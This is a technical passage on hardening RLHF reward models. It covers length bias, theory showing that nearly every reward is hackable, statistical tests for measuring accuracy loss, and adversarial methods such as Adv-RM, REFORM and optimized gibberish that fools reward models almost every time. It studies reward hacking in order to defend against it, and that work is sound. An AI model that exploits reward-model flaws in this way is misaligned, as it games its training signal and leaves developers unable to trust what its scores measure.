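One way to remove the length cue is to balance the training data. The developers of *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) sort pairs into groups by the difference in length, then even out the number of pairs in each group where the longer or the shorter response won. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data similarly, by discarding surplus pairs. They also tried random pairing, which adds training pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response taken from another prompt. (RRM, a method covered later under data augmentation, uses related pairs.)

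| Dataset | Always pick the longer answer | Ordinary reward model | Length-balanced data | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% | 72.6% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% | 80% |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and on WebGPT it left the reward model less accurate than always picking the longer answer. Part of this loss may come from the data that balancing discards. Random pairing discards no data, and on WebGPT it cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 without lowering accuracy. Some correlation remained, so this result doesn't show whether removing it completely would lower accuracy.

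The loss of accuracy did not predict how well the policies would do. On Stack, the simulated judges favored the policy trained with the balanced reward model over the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 57% of comparisons, although its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, they favored it in only 44%. Balancing lowered the RLCD reward model's accuracy by 7 points but barely reduced its correlation with length, from 0.67 to 0.62.

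ODIN tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. A length head and a quality head share one network, and training fits the sum of their scores to the human choices. Extra loss terms encourage the length head's score to follow length and the quality head's to be uncorrelated with it, and keep the two heads' weights orthogonal. Reinforcement learning uses only the quality head. Its scores had a rank correlation with length of 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy on the OpenAssistant test set fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

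This small overall change combines two larger, opposite ones. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people had chosen the longer response and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. If both changes stayed the same on other test sets, ODIN would be the more accurate model wherever the longer response wins fewer than about 58% of pairs. In OpenAssistant the longer response wins 66% of pairs, so ODIN loses accuracy there. It would probably gain accuracy on labels that favor length as little as WebGPT's do.

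The policies trained with ODIN were better. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the initial model, and at every average length from 210 tokens up, the best ODIN policies did better against it than the best policies trained with an ordinary reward model. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's policies to policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, at each of three lengths. The student study was small, with 60 prompts for each length, and its guidelines asked the students to consider brevity, though matching the lengths should have limited the effect of that instruction.

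A test set can also be biased against longer responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) built one, Arena-StyleConflict, from real Arena votes. It includes only pairs in which the user voted for the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Always picking the shorter response therefore scores 100%. A reward model that relies less on length should do better on this set almost automatically, so a gain doesn't show how the same change affects agreement with Arena votes as a whole.

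### How far annotators agree

Researchers can use how often annotators agree to estimate how much their disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the labelers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

A reward model's maximum accuracy can be higher than this agreement rate. Suppose a share q of annotators would choose the more popular response in a pair. A reward model that always picks that response matches a random annotator with probability q, whereas two random annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is the same for every pair, 73% agreement implies that q is 84%. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum accuracy is only 73%. The maximum lies between these two figures, so a reward model that scores 72% on such labels could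 be anywhere from 1 to 12 points below it.

High agreement is no proof that annotators are judging quality. If they all like long answers, this shared taste makes them agree more often.

### An illustration with one cue

A simple calculation shows how the same change to a reward model can lower accuracy on one set of labels and raise it on another. The numbers are invented. Each response has a quality s and an amount of formatting a, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Annotators choose between two responses by the sign of

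Δs + 0.3Δa + noise,

where Δ is the difference between the responses and the noise is normal with variance 2. The reward model's score is s + wa, so w is the weight it gives to formatting. If ρ is the correlation between the difference in scores and the annotators' variable above, then

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, with ρ = 2(1 + 0.3w) / √(2(1 + w²) · 4.18).

At w = 0.3, the reward model gives formatting the same weight as the annotators do, and it reaches ρ = 0.722 and an accuracy of 75.7%, the highest any reward model can reach on these labels. At w = 0, ρ falls to 0.692 and accuracy to 74.3%.

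Now let the true value of a response be s − a², so that too much formatting makes it worse. The policy starts with an average of 0 for both s and a. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the initial probability of each response by exp(score/β), a standard result that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also use. Here this shifts the averages of s and a along the direction (1, w). A shift of length t has a KL divergence of t²/2 and changes the average true value by

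t/√(1 + w²) − w²t²/(1 + w²).

With w = 0.3, true value peaks at t = 5.8, where the KL divergence is about 17, and then falls. By t = 11.6 the entire gain has disappeared, although the reward model's score has risen throughout. With w = 0, true value keeps rising.

| Weight on formatting (w) | Accuracy on the annotators' labels | Accuracy on labels without the bias | Gain in true value at t = 5.8 | True value peaks at |
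|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.7% | 73.7% | 2.8 | t = 5.8 |
| 0.15 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 5.0 | t = 22.5 |
| 0 | 74.3% | 75.0% | 5.8 | no peak |

The third column replaces the annotators with raters who are just as noisy but ignore formatting, so they choose by Δs plus noise. Removing the cue lowers accuracy by 1.4 points on the annotators' labels and raises it by 1.3 points on these raters' labels. The reward models and policies are the same in both tests. A reported drop in accuracy from hardening is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who labeled the test set and what they were asked to judge.

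Halving the weight lowers accuracy only about a quarter as much as removing it, because accuracy changes slowly near its maximum. Halving also recovers most of the true value lost at t = 5.8. This pattern depends on the invented curve for true value, but it suggests that a developer can sometimes get much of the benefit of hardening before accuracy drops noticeably.

Agreement between annotators is a poor check on bias. Two of the biased annotators would agree on 67.5% of pairs, and two of the unbiased ones on 66.7%.

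### When people want the length

Longer answers are often better because they can contain more information, and headers and lists can make them easier to use. When the longer answer is better, a reward model that ignores length loses accuracy because it misjudges quality. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier methods lowered accuracy by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. Their adaptive method is meant to reduce needless length while preserving accuracy.

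To include this reply in the illustration, suppose the annotators are right that formatting is worth 0.3 per unit at first, but each additional unit is worth less, so that true value is s + 0.3a − 0.05a². At t = 5.8, the reward model with w = 0.3 now produces a gain of 5.9, slightly more than the 5.8 from the model that ignores formatting. It stays ahead until t reaches about 10.7. Beyond that point, the policy adds more formatting than it is worth, because the score rises by the same amount for every extra unit. To prevent this, the reward model's score for formatting would have to level off.

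*One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more precise goal than ignoring length. Length should make no difference to the score when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone never lifts a wrong answer above a right one. The paper tests this with correct answers to school math questions, written at different lengths, including verbose versions that average 477 words. This separates length from quality, which ordinary preference pairs cannot do. It works best in subjects like math, where a writer can lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct.

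Penalizing length directly can do harm. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on every token and increased the penalty across runs. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the share of open-ended factual questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without the penalty changed neither accuracy on these questions nor confidence. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the harm.

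They point out that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already score confident answers higher. Length is also linked to flattery. When eight models advised people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore also increase flattery, although the training runs that used one showed no significant change in it.

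### Why only a trivial reward is safe against every policy

Removing one cue leaves others for the policy to exploit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other. If the policy can assign any probabilities to its responses, a reward model is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value.

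Policies can exploit even a reward model with perfect preference accuracy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true qualities 2, 1 and 0, and a reward model scores them 2, 1.5 and 0, ranking every pair correctly. A policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 in both quality and score. A policy that always gives the middle response averages 1 in quality and 1.5 in score. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score but lowers the quality. To prevent this, the gaps between scores must also be proportional to the gaps in true quality.

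The general proof relies on average reward being linear in how often the policy takes each action. If two non-trivial rewards differ in more than scale and a constant, some small change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Such a change is possible within any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set can move slightly in every direction without leaving it. Skalse and colleagues show that this result covers all policies with a nearly optimal score and all nearly deterministic policies. By the same reasoning, it covers all policies within a given KL divergence of an ordinary reference policy. A KL penalty can therefore limit how much quality a policy loses, but it does not make the reward model unhackable.

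Restricting policies to a finite set can make a reward model unhackable. This happens in the example above if a policy must always give the same response to a prompt, which rules out the 60–40 mixture. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, some non-trivial reward is unhackable without being equivalent to the true one.

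They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot cannot randomize. Any increase in that reward means a net gain of at least one counted room, and neglecting the kitchen can at most cancel that gain. A reward that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the two rooms are worth more. Similarly, ignoring length in a reward model is safest when length matters little compared with the differences in quality that the model still scores.

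A useful reward model can still work in practice despite the theorem. In the illustration with one cue, even the reward model with w = 0 is hackable, because some policy could raise s slightly while raising a enormously, but optimizing s never moves the policy in that direction. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

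Developers can also ask for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the corrected reward. If training moves from the reference policy to that best policy and raises the corrected reward, the true reward does not fall. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies in between, or any other policy where training might end.

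## How to measure a change in accuracy and a change in exploitability

No useful reward model is safe against every policy, so hardening can reduce exploitability but not eliminate it. To judge a hardening method, a developer has to measure how much exploitability and accuracy each fell. Both measurements are easy to get wrong. A one-point drop in accuracy is smaller than the sampling error of many test sets, and a weak test of exploitability can make a badly flawed reward model look robust.

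### Training a fair comparison

The ordinary and hardened models should start from the same pretrained network and train on the same comparisons for the same number of steps. If hardening adds training pairs, a second ordinary model should get an equal number of extra ordinary pairs, because more data can raise accuracy enough to offset the loss from hardening. The models should also get equal tuning effort, because a developer who tries twenty settings for the hardened model but keeps the defaults for the ordinary one will probably underestimate how much accuracy hardening loses.

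Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, made a comparison worth copying, although they studied softened labels, not hardening itself. A softened label gives the chosen response a probability of about 96% of winning instead of 100%, which discourages very large margins. They trained 45 reward models on softened labels and 15 on ordinary ones, using five losses but the same small network and the same 99,926 pairs. They matched each softened model to an ordinary one with the same loss and the same random seed, which fixes the initial weights and other random choices in training.

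### Counting the pairs that only one model ranks correctly

Both models should then score the same test pairs. Suppose there are 8,000 pairs, and both models rank the same 5,600 correctly and the same 1,600 wrongly. Of the remaining 800, only the ordinary model is right on 440, and only the hardened model is right on 360. Accuracy is 75.5% for the ordinary model and 74.5% for the hardened one.

The 7,200 pairs on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. If hardening had made no difference, each of the other 800 would be equally likely to favor either model. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, call the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, checks for a departure from that even split:

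χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two counts. Here χ² is 80²/800 = 8. With no real difference, a value of 8 or more would turn up only 0.5% of the time, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. A reader who has only the two percentages can't run this test, because the same percentages are compatible with many values of b and c.

On small test sets, sampling noise can hide a real drop in accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* pairs is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which is 2.1 points for 63% on 512 pairs. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) tested REFORM, a method covered in the next section, on two samples of this size. Accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF, a difference of three pairs, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, a difference of about nine. If the models with and without REFORM disagreed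 on 10% of pairs, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1 on HH-RLHF, and from a loss of 4.5 to a gain of 1.0 on BeaverTails. The true drop may well have been minimal, as the paper concludes, but a drop of three points would also fit these results.

### How many pairs a one-point drop requires

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for the number of pairs a paired test needs. With D for the share of pairs that only one model gets right and δ for the drop in accuracy, it comes to

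N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (D − δ²) / δ².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. For D = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, N is 7.84 × 0.0999/0.0001, or about 7,800 pairs.

| Share of pairs only one model gets right | Pairs needed for a 0.5-point drop | For a 1-point drop | For a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 970 |
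| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 62,800 | 15,700 | 3,900 |

A developer can estimate D from validation pairs before paying for test labels. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how often two models agreed on validation data and how often they agreed on test data.

Scoring the two models on different samples would be much less efficient, taking about 29,800 pairs for each model to tell 75% from 74%. Several standard calculators handle only separate samples, and people who score both models on the same sample tend to correct the output by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results. Kotawala shows that with three of the five tools and formulas he compared, this correction gives half the right number. To tell 65% from 60% at a correlation of 0.3, for example, it gives 515 pairs instead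 of 1,028.

With too few pairs, a significant result is unlikely, and any that occurs is misleading. Suppose the true drop is one point, D is 10% and the test set has 512 pairs. Only a measured change of at least 2.7 points would be significant, and that would happen about 11% of the time. Every significant drop would therefore be at least 2.7 times the true one. Card and colleagues warn that when researchers publish only significant findings, such errors distort the literature. For hardening, the bigger problem may be the opposite habit of favoring nonsignificant results, since a method's developers would like to find no drop and a small test set will usually not show a significant one.

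Showing that hardening doesn't reduce accuracy requires a different test. The developer first chooses the largest acceptable drop, say one point, and then checks whether the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. If hardening has no effect on accuracy and D is 10%, a test set of about 10,500 pairs gives a 95% interval an 80% chance of fitting within one point of zero. Lin and colleagues applied this standard to 22,561 pairs. Their fifteen average differences ranged from −0.23 to +0.19 points, and every interval stayed within one point of zero after correction for multiple comparisons. They could therefore rule out a drop of more than one point on those pairs, but a drop of half a point remained possible for several of the models.

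### Seeds and categories

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but a developer usually wants to compare two training methods. Lin and colleagues' ordinary models with the standard loss reached 74.32%, 74.55% and 74.88% accuracy on three seeds. That 0.56-point spread, from the seed alone, is nearly as large as the drop REFORM showed on HH-RLHF. With a single run of each method, seed variation could easily hide a real half-point drop in accuracy or create a false one.

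The remedy is to train both models on several seeds and average the differences. To get an interval, Lin and colleagues repeatedly resampled their seeds and prompts and recomputed the average each time. They resampled prompts rather than individual pairs because their 22,561 pairs shared 12,554 prompts, and pairs with the same prompt are not independent. Ignoring such groups makes results look more certain than they are. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, Kotawala found that the test set was too small to support four of the nine gaps between adjacent models. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised that number to six. Three seeds are a very small sample of possible training runs, so even a careful interval based on them is rough.

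Overall accuracy should be reported with a breakdown by category, because a small overall change can hide larger, opposite changes within categories, as it did for ODIN. But each category has fewer pairs, so its accuracy is measured less precisely, and testing many categories produces false alarms. If ten independent categories have no real change and each is tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 40%. The Holm procedure corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a human-preference benchmark for advertising in model responses, uses the Holm procedure with McNemar's test.

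Testing several hardening strengths raises the same problem. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends fitting a single statistical model to all the scores, with a separate term for each question. This keeps the benefit of pairing when comparing more than two models.

### Choices that hide or invent a cost

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose one to report. If they choose the one that scores highest on the benchmark they report, its score will tend to overstate its accuracy, because they have selected partly for luck. Suppose ten checkpoints of a hardened model are equally accurate, and any two of them disagree on 10% of pairs. On 512 pairs, the best of the ten will on average score 1.5 points above its true accuracy, which is enough to hide a 1.5-point loss of accuracy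 from hardening. On 8,000 pairs, the average overstatement is still 0.4 points. If developers select only the ordinary model's checkpoint this way, hardening will appear to reduce accuracy by the same amount even if it has no effect.

Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by always using the final checkpoint. Choosing on separate pairs also works. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, chose the strength of their hardening on a development set separate from the pairs on which they reported results.

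Random errors in the test labels tend to hide a drop in accuracy. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a true drop of δ appears as only (1 − 2e)δ, because the test credits the wrong model on each mislabeled pair where the two models disagree. The errors don't change how many pairs the models disagree on, so the noise is no smaller. With 10% of labels wrong, a one-point drop appears as 0.8 points, and detecting it takes about 12,300 pairs instead of 7,800. Systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers regardless of quality, can make accuracy appear to drop when it hasn't. Careful raters need to rejudge only the pairs on which the models disagree, since only those affect the measured difference.

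Accuracy may not reveal errors in the training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF before training and found that accuracy and the average margin did not fall together. A reward model trained on pure noise still scored responses in order of length. The average margin is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy.

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, can distort a comparison between ordinary and hardened models in either direction. Suppose 10% of the test pairs also appeared in training. An ordinary model that memorized them might rank 95% of those correctly and 73% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 75.2%. If hardening prevents memorization and changes nothing else, the hardened model scores 73%, a drop of 2.2 points even though accuracy on unseen pairs is the same. Hardening that adds training data can have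 the opposite effect, since the added examples may overlap with the benchmark and raise only the hardened model's score. Lin and colleagues found overlapping prompts in 2,245 of their original 24,806 evaluation pairs, or 9%, and removed them. They matched prompts after ignoring capitals and spacing, which would not catch paraphrases.

### Fixed pairs of good and exploiting responses

The easiest way to test exploitability is with a fixed set of pairs, each with a good response and a worse one that exploits a known weakness. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces one such test, PreferenceHack. In its text portion, a language model rewrites incorrect answers to make them longer, put them into a structured format or give them a positive tone. The reward model passes if it scores the correct answer higher. Each kind of bias has 920 test pairs, so if the original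 and modified reward models give different results on 10% of them, the test can reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in the pass rate.

A test on fixed pairs can use the same paired statistics as a test of accuracy, and anyone can repeat it. Averages can mislead here too. On RewardHackBench, the test set that Liu and colleagues built for HARVE, reward models with good overall results failed badly in particular categories.

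The main weakness is that somebody has to think of each exploit in advance. A reward model trained to resist length and formatting exploits will do well on a test of those exploits, whatever other flaws remain. If the exploiting responses came from attacks on the ordinary model, the hardened one may pass simply because it has different flaws.

A related test makes a fixed edit to a response and measures how much the score changes. Shrinking all of a model's scores also shrinks this change, which can make the model look more robust than it is. With the standard loss, softening all labels from the same source equally seemed to make Lin and colleagues' reward models less sensitive to edits of length, tone and agreement, by 6.7% of the ordinary model's average margin. When they shrank the ordinary model's scores until its average margin matched the softened model's, this advantage disappeared.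 The shrunken model was slightly less sensitive than the softened one, but the difference was within the range of chance. With one of the other losses, an advantage of 3.2% remained after this check. The check needs only a second set of ordinary pairs on which to match the margins.

### Searching for adversarial examples

A search can find flaws that nobody listed. The attacker generates or edits responses, scores them with the reward model, and looks for bad ones with high scores. Examples include Bukharin and colleagues' attack, Adv-RM, and the edits that Tamber and colleagues make to rejected responses. The result depends heavily on how many responses the attacker may try, how long they may be, what kinds of text it may use, and whether it can learn from earlier attempts.

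*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily a reward model can be exploited. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the target's score, with the scores as its only feedback. They altered its output so that the reward model received meaningless text instead of prose. They trained the attacker on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested it on 100 prompts from another source, with eight responses to each. An attack succeeded if the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The researchers tried two versions of the attack and repeated both on a related reward model built on Qwen.

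| Input | Average score, Llama reward model | Success rate | Average score, Qwen reward model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

A developer who tested the Llama reward model on random gibberish would have concluded that it was completely robust. Against the same reward model, the second version of the attack succeeded 1.1% of the time with an untrained attacker and 100% of the time with a trained one.

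Response length also affected whether the flaw was visible. When Zhang and colleagues cut the first version's responses short, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full 2,048. A test that scored only the shortened responses would have missed the flaw, though an attacker trained to write shorter responses might have found a different one.

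This attacker was less constrained than most policies because it had no KL penalty and the alteration took it directly to text that a policy starting from ordinary prose would be very unlikely to produce. The study therefore shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that a learning attacker can find it, but not that ordinary RLHF would. Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on such text as a defense but leave it to future work, so their results do not show how much removing the flaw would reduce accuracy.

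A small attack budget makes a reward model look harder to exploit than it is. If a share p of the attacker's attempts would succeed, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose hardening cuts p from 1% to 0.1%. With 10 attempts per prompt, the success rate falls from 9.6% to 1.0%, which looks like an almost complete fix. With 5,000 attempts, it falls only from 100% to 99.3%. A policy trained with reinforcement learning makes many attempts (Zhang and colleagues' attacker made 512 at every training step), and p grows because training makes successful attempts more likely to be repeated.

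Researchers often keep searches small to limit cost. Pathmanathan and Huang, for instance, allowed one round of sampling per test example. A small search can find useful training examples, but a low success rate from one is weak evidence of robustness. A developer should run a fresh search against the hardened model and report the success rate at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget, the true rate is higher. Someone also has to check that the responses counted as successes are actually bad, since an edit that improves a response deserves a higher score.

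### Training a policy against the reward model

The most direct test is to train a policy against each reward model and track a gold reward during training, as Gao and colleagues did. Unlike a success rate, this measures how much quality the policy loses, and it covers whatever flaws the policy finds. It also takes the most compute, because each reward model needs its own training runs, preferably over several seeds.

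Policies trained on the original and hardened reward models should be compared at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. After the same number of steps, the policy trained on the hardened model may have moved less, especially if hardening shrank the scores, and a policy that has barely moved has had little chance to exploit the reward model. Light optimization also gives little chance for exploitation. Best-of-16, one of the three methods Pathmanathan and Huang used, has a KL divergence of only 1.8, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Their other two methods train the policy, which can move it further.

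The gold reward can also share the reward model's flaws. If the judge is a language model that also scores long answers higher, it will reward a policy that has learned to pad. Human raters are safer when they know what to disregard, but they can't judge every checkpoint. One training run also explores only the responses that its starting policy, prompts and KL budget lead it to. Finding no exploitation in that run is weak evidence that a stronger policy or a longer run wouldn't exploit the reward model, so it is worth searching for exploits as well.

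### Checking a claim of robustness at no cost

| What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Same base model, data and tuning effort for both models | Extra data or tuning can offset a real loss |
| Name and size of the test set, and who labeled it | Biased labels can invent a cost, and random errors can hide one |
| Number of pairs that only one model gets right | Without it, nobody can run a paired test |
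| An interval for the change in accuracy | "No significant drop" may only mean too few pairs |
| Several training seeds | One seed can shift accuracy by half a point |
| Results by category | Gains in one category can conceal losses in another |
| Checkpoint and hardening strength chosen on separate pairs | Picking the best test score rewards luck |
| A check for test prompts in the training data | Memorized pairs can distort the difference either way |
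| A fresh search against the hardened model, at several budgets | Old attacks and small searches miss new flaws |
| Gold reward at equal KL divergence, with the judge named | A policy that has barely moved looks safe, and a judge can share the reward model's biases |

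## Hardening with adversarial examples

A developer who finds a response that a reward model overrates can label it as the worse response in a pair and train the model on that pair. In published results, this has usually changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, and most of those changes are too small for the tests to detect reliably. The one large drop in accuracy came from training on adversarial examples alone.

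### Training an attacker to find overrated responses

Bukharin and colleagues train the attacking language model in Adv-RM by reinforcement learning. Since a high score from the target reward model doesn't show that a response is bad, they use a second reward model as a rough check. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker earns

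r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ is above a threshold T,

and a much lower reward otherwise. T is the average score that the target gives to the initial policy's responses to the same prompt, and λ is between 8 and 12.

The large λ stops the attacker from finding responses that both models score highly but by different amounts. With λ = 1, a response scored 6 by the target and 3 by the second model gives the attacker a reward of 3, the same as a response scored 1 and −2. With λ = 10, the first response gives −24 and the second gives 21. In an experiment with a gold reward model, 93% of attacks on the training prompts produced a response that the target scored above average and the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The rate fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight and to zero when the threshold was removed.

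Disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the gold reward among the initial policy's responses (−0.05), but strongly negatively correlated with it among the attacker's responses (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues therefore use disagreement to find training examples and advise against penalizing it throughout policy training.

They keep only responses that score above T and provoke unusually strong disagreement. Each becomes the rejected response in a new pair, and the chosen response is an ordinary one from the initial policy with an above-average score. Nobody has to label these pairs. They add about 1,000 of the pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. They then run the attacker against the new model. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeds.

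On RewardBench, the hardened model scored slightly higher overall:

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.21% | 61.18% | 85.41% | 89.38% | 83.29% |
| Adv-RM | 96.09% | 64.04% | 85.14% | 90.70% | 83.99% |
| Change (points) | −1.12 | +2.86 | −0.27 | +1.32 | +0.70 |

The drop in Chat is only four pairs out of 358, which is weak evidence of a real loss in agreement with human preferences. Even if the two models differed on only those four pairs, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The gain in Chat-Hard is 13 pairs out of 456. It would be statistically significant only if the models differed on 43 pairs or fewer, and that number can't be worked out from the published percentages.

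Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoints to keep, evaluating every 10 training steps and trying several learning rates. This favors the hardened checkpoints that lost the least accuracy, so the result shows that a hardened checkpoint can match an ordinary one on RewardBench, but it is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a typical one would lose.

The gain in robustness is easier to see. In an experiment with real preference data, where judge models compared outputs on 128 held-out prompts, the policy trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the initial model for two to three times as many steps as the one trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM, which the next section covers, was the strongest alternative. In the experiment with a gold reward, however, Adv-RM raised peak performance only slightly. It mainly prevented the later decline, so a developer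 who can tell when quality peaks and stops training there would gain little from it.

The final policy's gold reward was highest with about 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell with more. Bukharin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since the attacker's responses are not very diverse. This test measured the policy rather than the reward model, so it remains unclear whether the reward model's accuracy also fell.

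Two rounds of Adv-RM also triple the compute, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. Ordinary training takes 32 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 to train the attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model.

### Using the reward model to steer its own attack

REFORM, by Pathmanathan and Huang, finds adversarial examples without reinforcement learning. A language model writes a response one token at a time, and at each step the reward model scores the five most likely continuations. REFORM produces overrated bad responses by starting from a language model trained on reversed preferences and favoring tokens that raise the score. It produces underrated good responses by starting from a model trained on the normal preferences and favoring tokens that lower the score. The selection rule also factors in how likely each token is, to keep the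 text readable. The procedure is only an approximation because it relies on scores for unfinished responses, which the reward model wasn't trained to score.

In one example, the prompt asks how to carry out a cyberattack on a bank and profit from it. Both responses in the dataset explain how, and the reward model scored them 3.28 and 2.08. REFORM generated a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, which scored −1.21. Training the reward model on the refusal as the better response should make it reward the refusal's content despite the spelling.

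Pathmanathan and Huang make such variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which they consider the most influential. They keep the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking, pair each with the response its original was compared against, and retrain the model from scratch on the old and new pairs. This enlarges the training set by only 10%.

The robustness test for REFORM used a language model to make responses wordier, misspell or capitalize harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less with REFORM than with ordinary training, although capitalization was a partial exception. According to the paper's formula, the test changes the chosen response and checks whether the reward model still scores it above the rejected one. It therefore measures whether the reward model underrates good responses, whereas a policy exploits bad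 responses that the model overrates.

On unmodified pairs, REFORM had a net loss of about three pairs out of 512 on HH-RLHF and nine on BeaverTails. McNemar's statistic must reach 3.84 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level. A net loss of three pairs means the two models disagree on at least three, so the statistic on HH-RLHF is at most 3²/3 = 3 and the drop cannot be significant.

For BeaverTails, the statistic reaches 3.84 only if the two models disagree on 21 pairs or fewer, about 4% of the test set. They probably disagree on more, because REFORM both adds data and retrains from scratch. *Aligning to Illusions* found that swapping 10% of the training labels changed how a reward model ranked 11% of pairs. Reliably detecting a drop of this size would take about 2,600 pairs if the models disagreed on 10% of them. The results therefore don't show whether REFORM lowers accuracy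 or preserves it.

A version of REFORM that needs less training lowered accuracy much more. Pathmanathan and Huang took the finished BeaverTails reward model and trained it further on the adversarial pairs alone, instead of retraining on all the data. Its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, a net loss of 88 of the 512 test pairs, which left it statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The test statistic would still be 15 even if the two models had disagreed on every pair, so the drop is too large to be sampling noise.

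Adding a penalty for changing the network's final internal representation of each response raised accuracy only to 52.32%. This may be partly because the penalty does not directly constrain the output layer, which turns that representation into a score. Retraining from scratch on the full dataset brought accuracy back to 67.01%, evidently because the dataset included the ordinary comparisons.

Policies trained or selected with the fully retrained reward model were about as good as before. A judge model rated their responses slightly less harmful under best-of-16 and two training methods, and the effect on diversity was mixed.

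### Penalizing edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues compare five kinds of adversarial training on the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. Three of them edit a response and add a penalty to the usual loss:

w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))².

If an edit raises the score by 2 points, the penalty is 4w, and if it lowers the score, the penalty is zero. The hardening strength w sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary loss. One method of editing makes random changes, such as swapping characters or deleting words. Another, HotFlip, uses the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. A third inserts an unrelated sentence.

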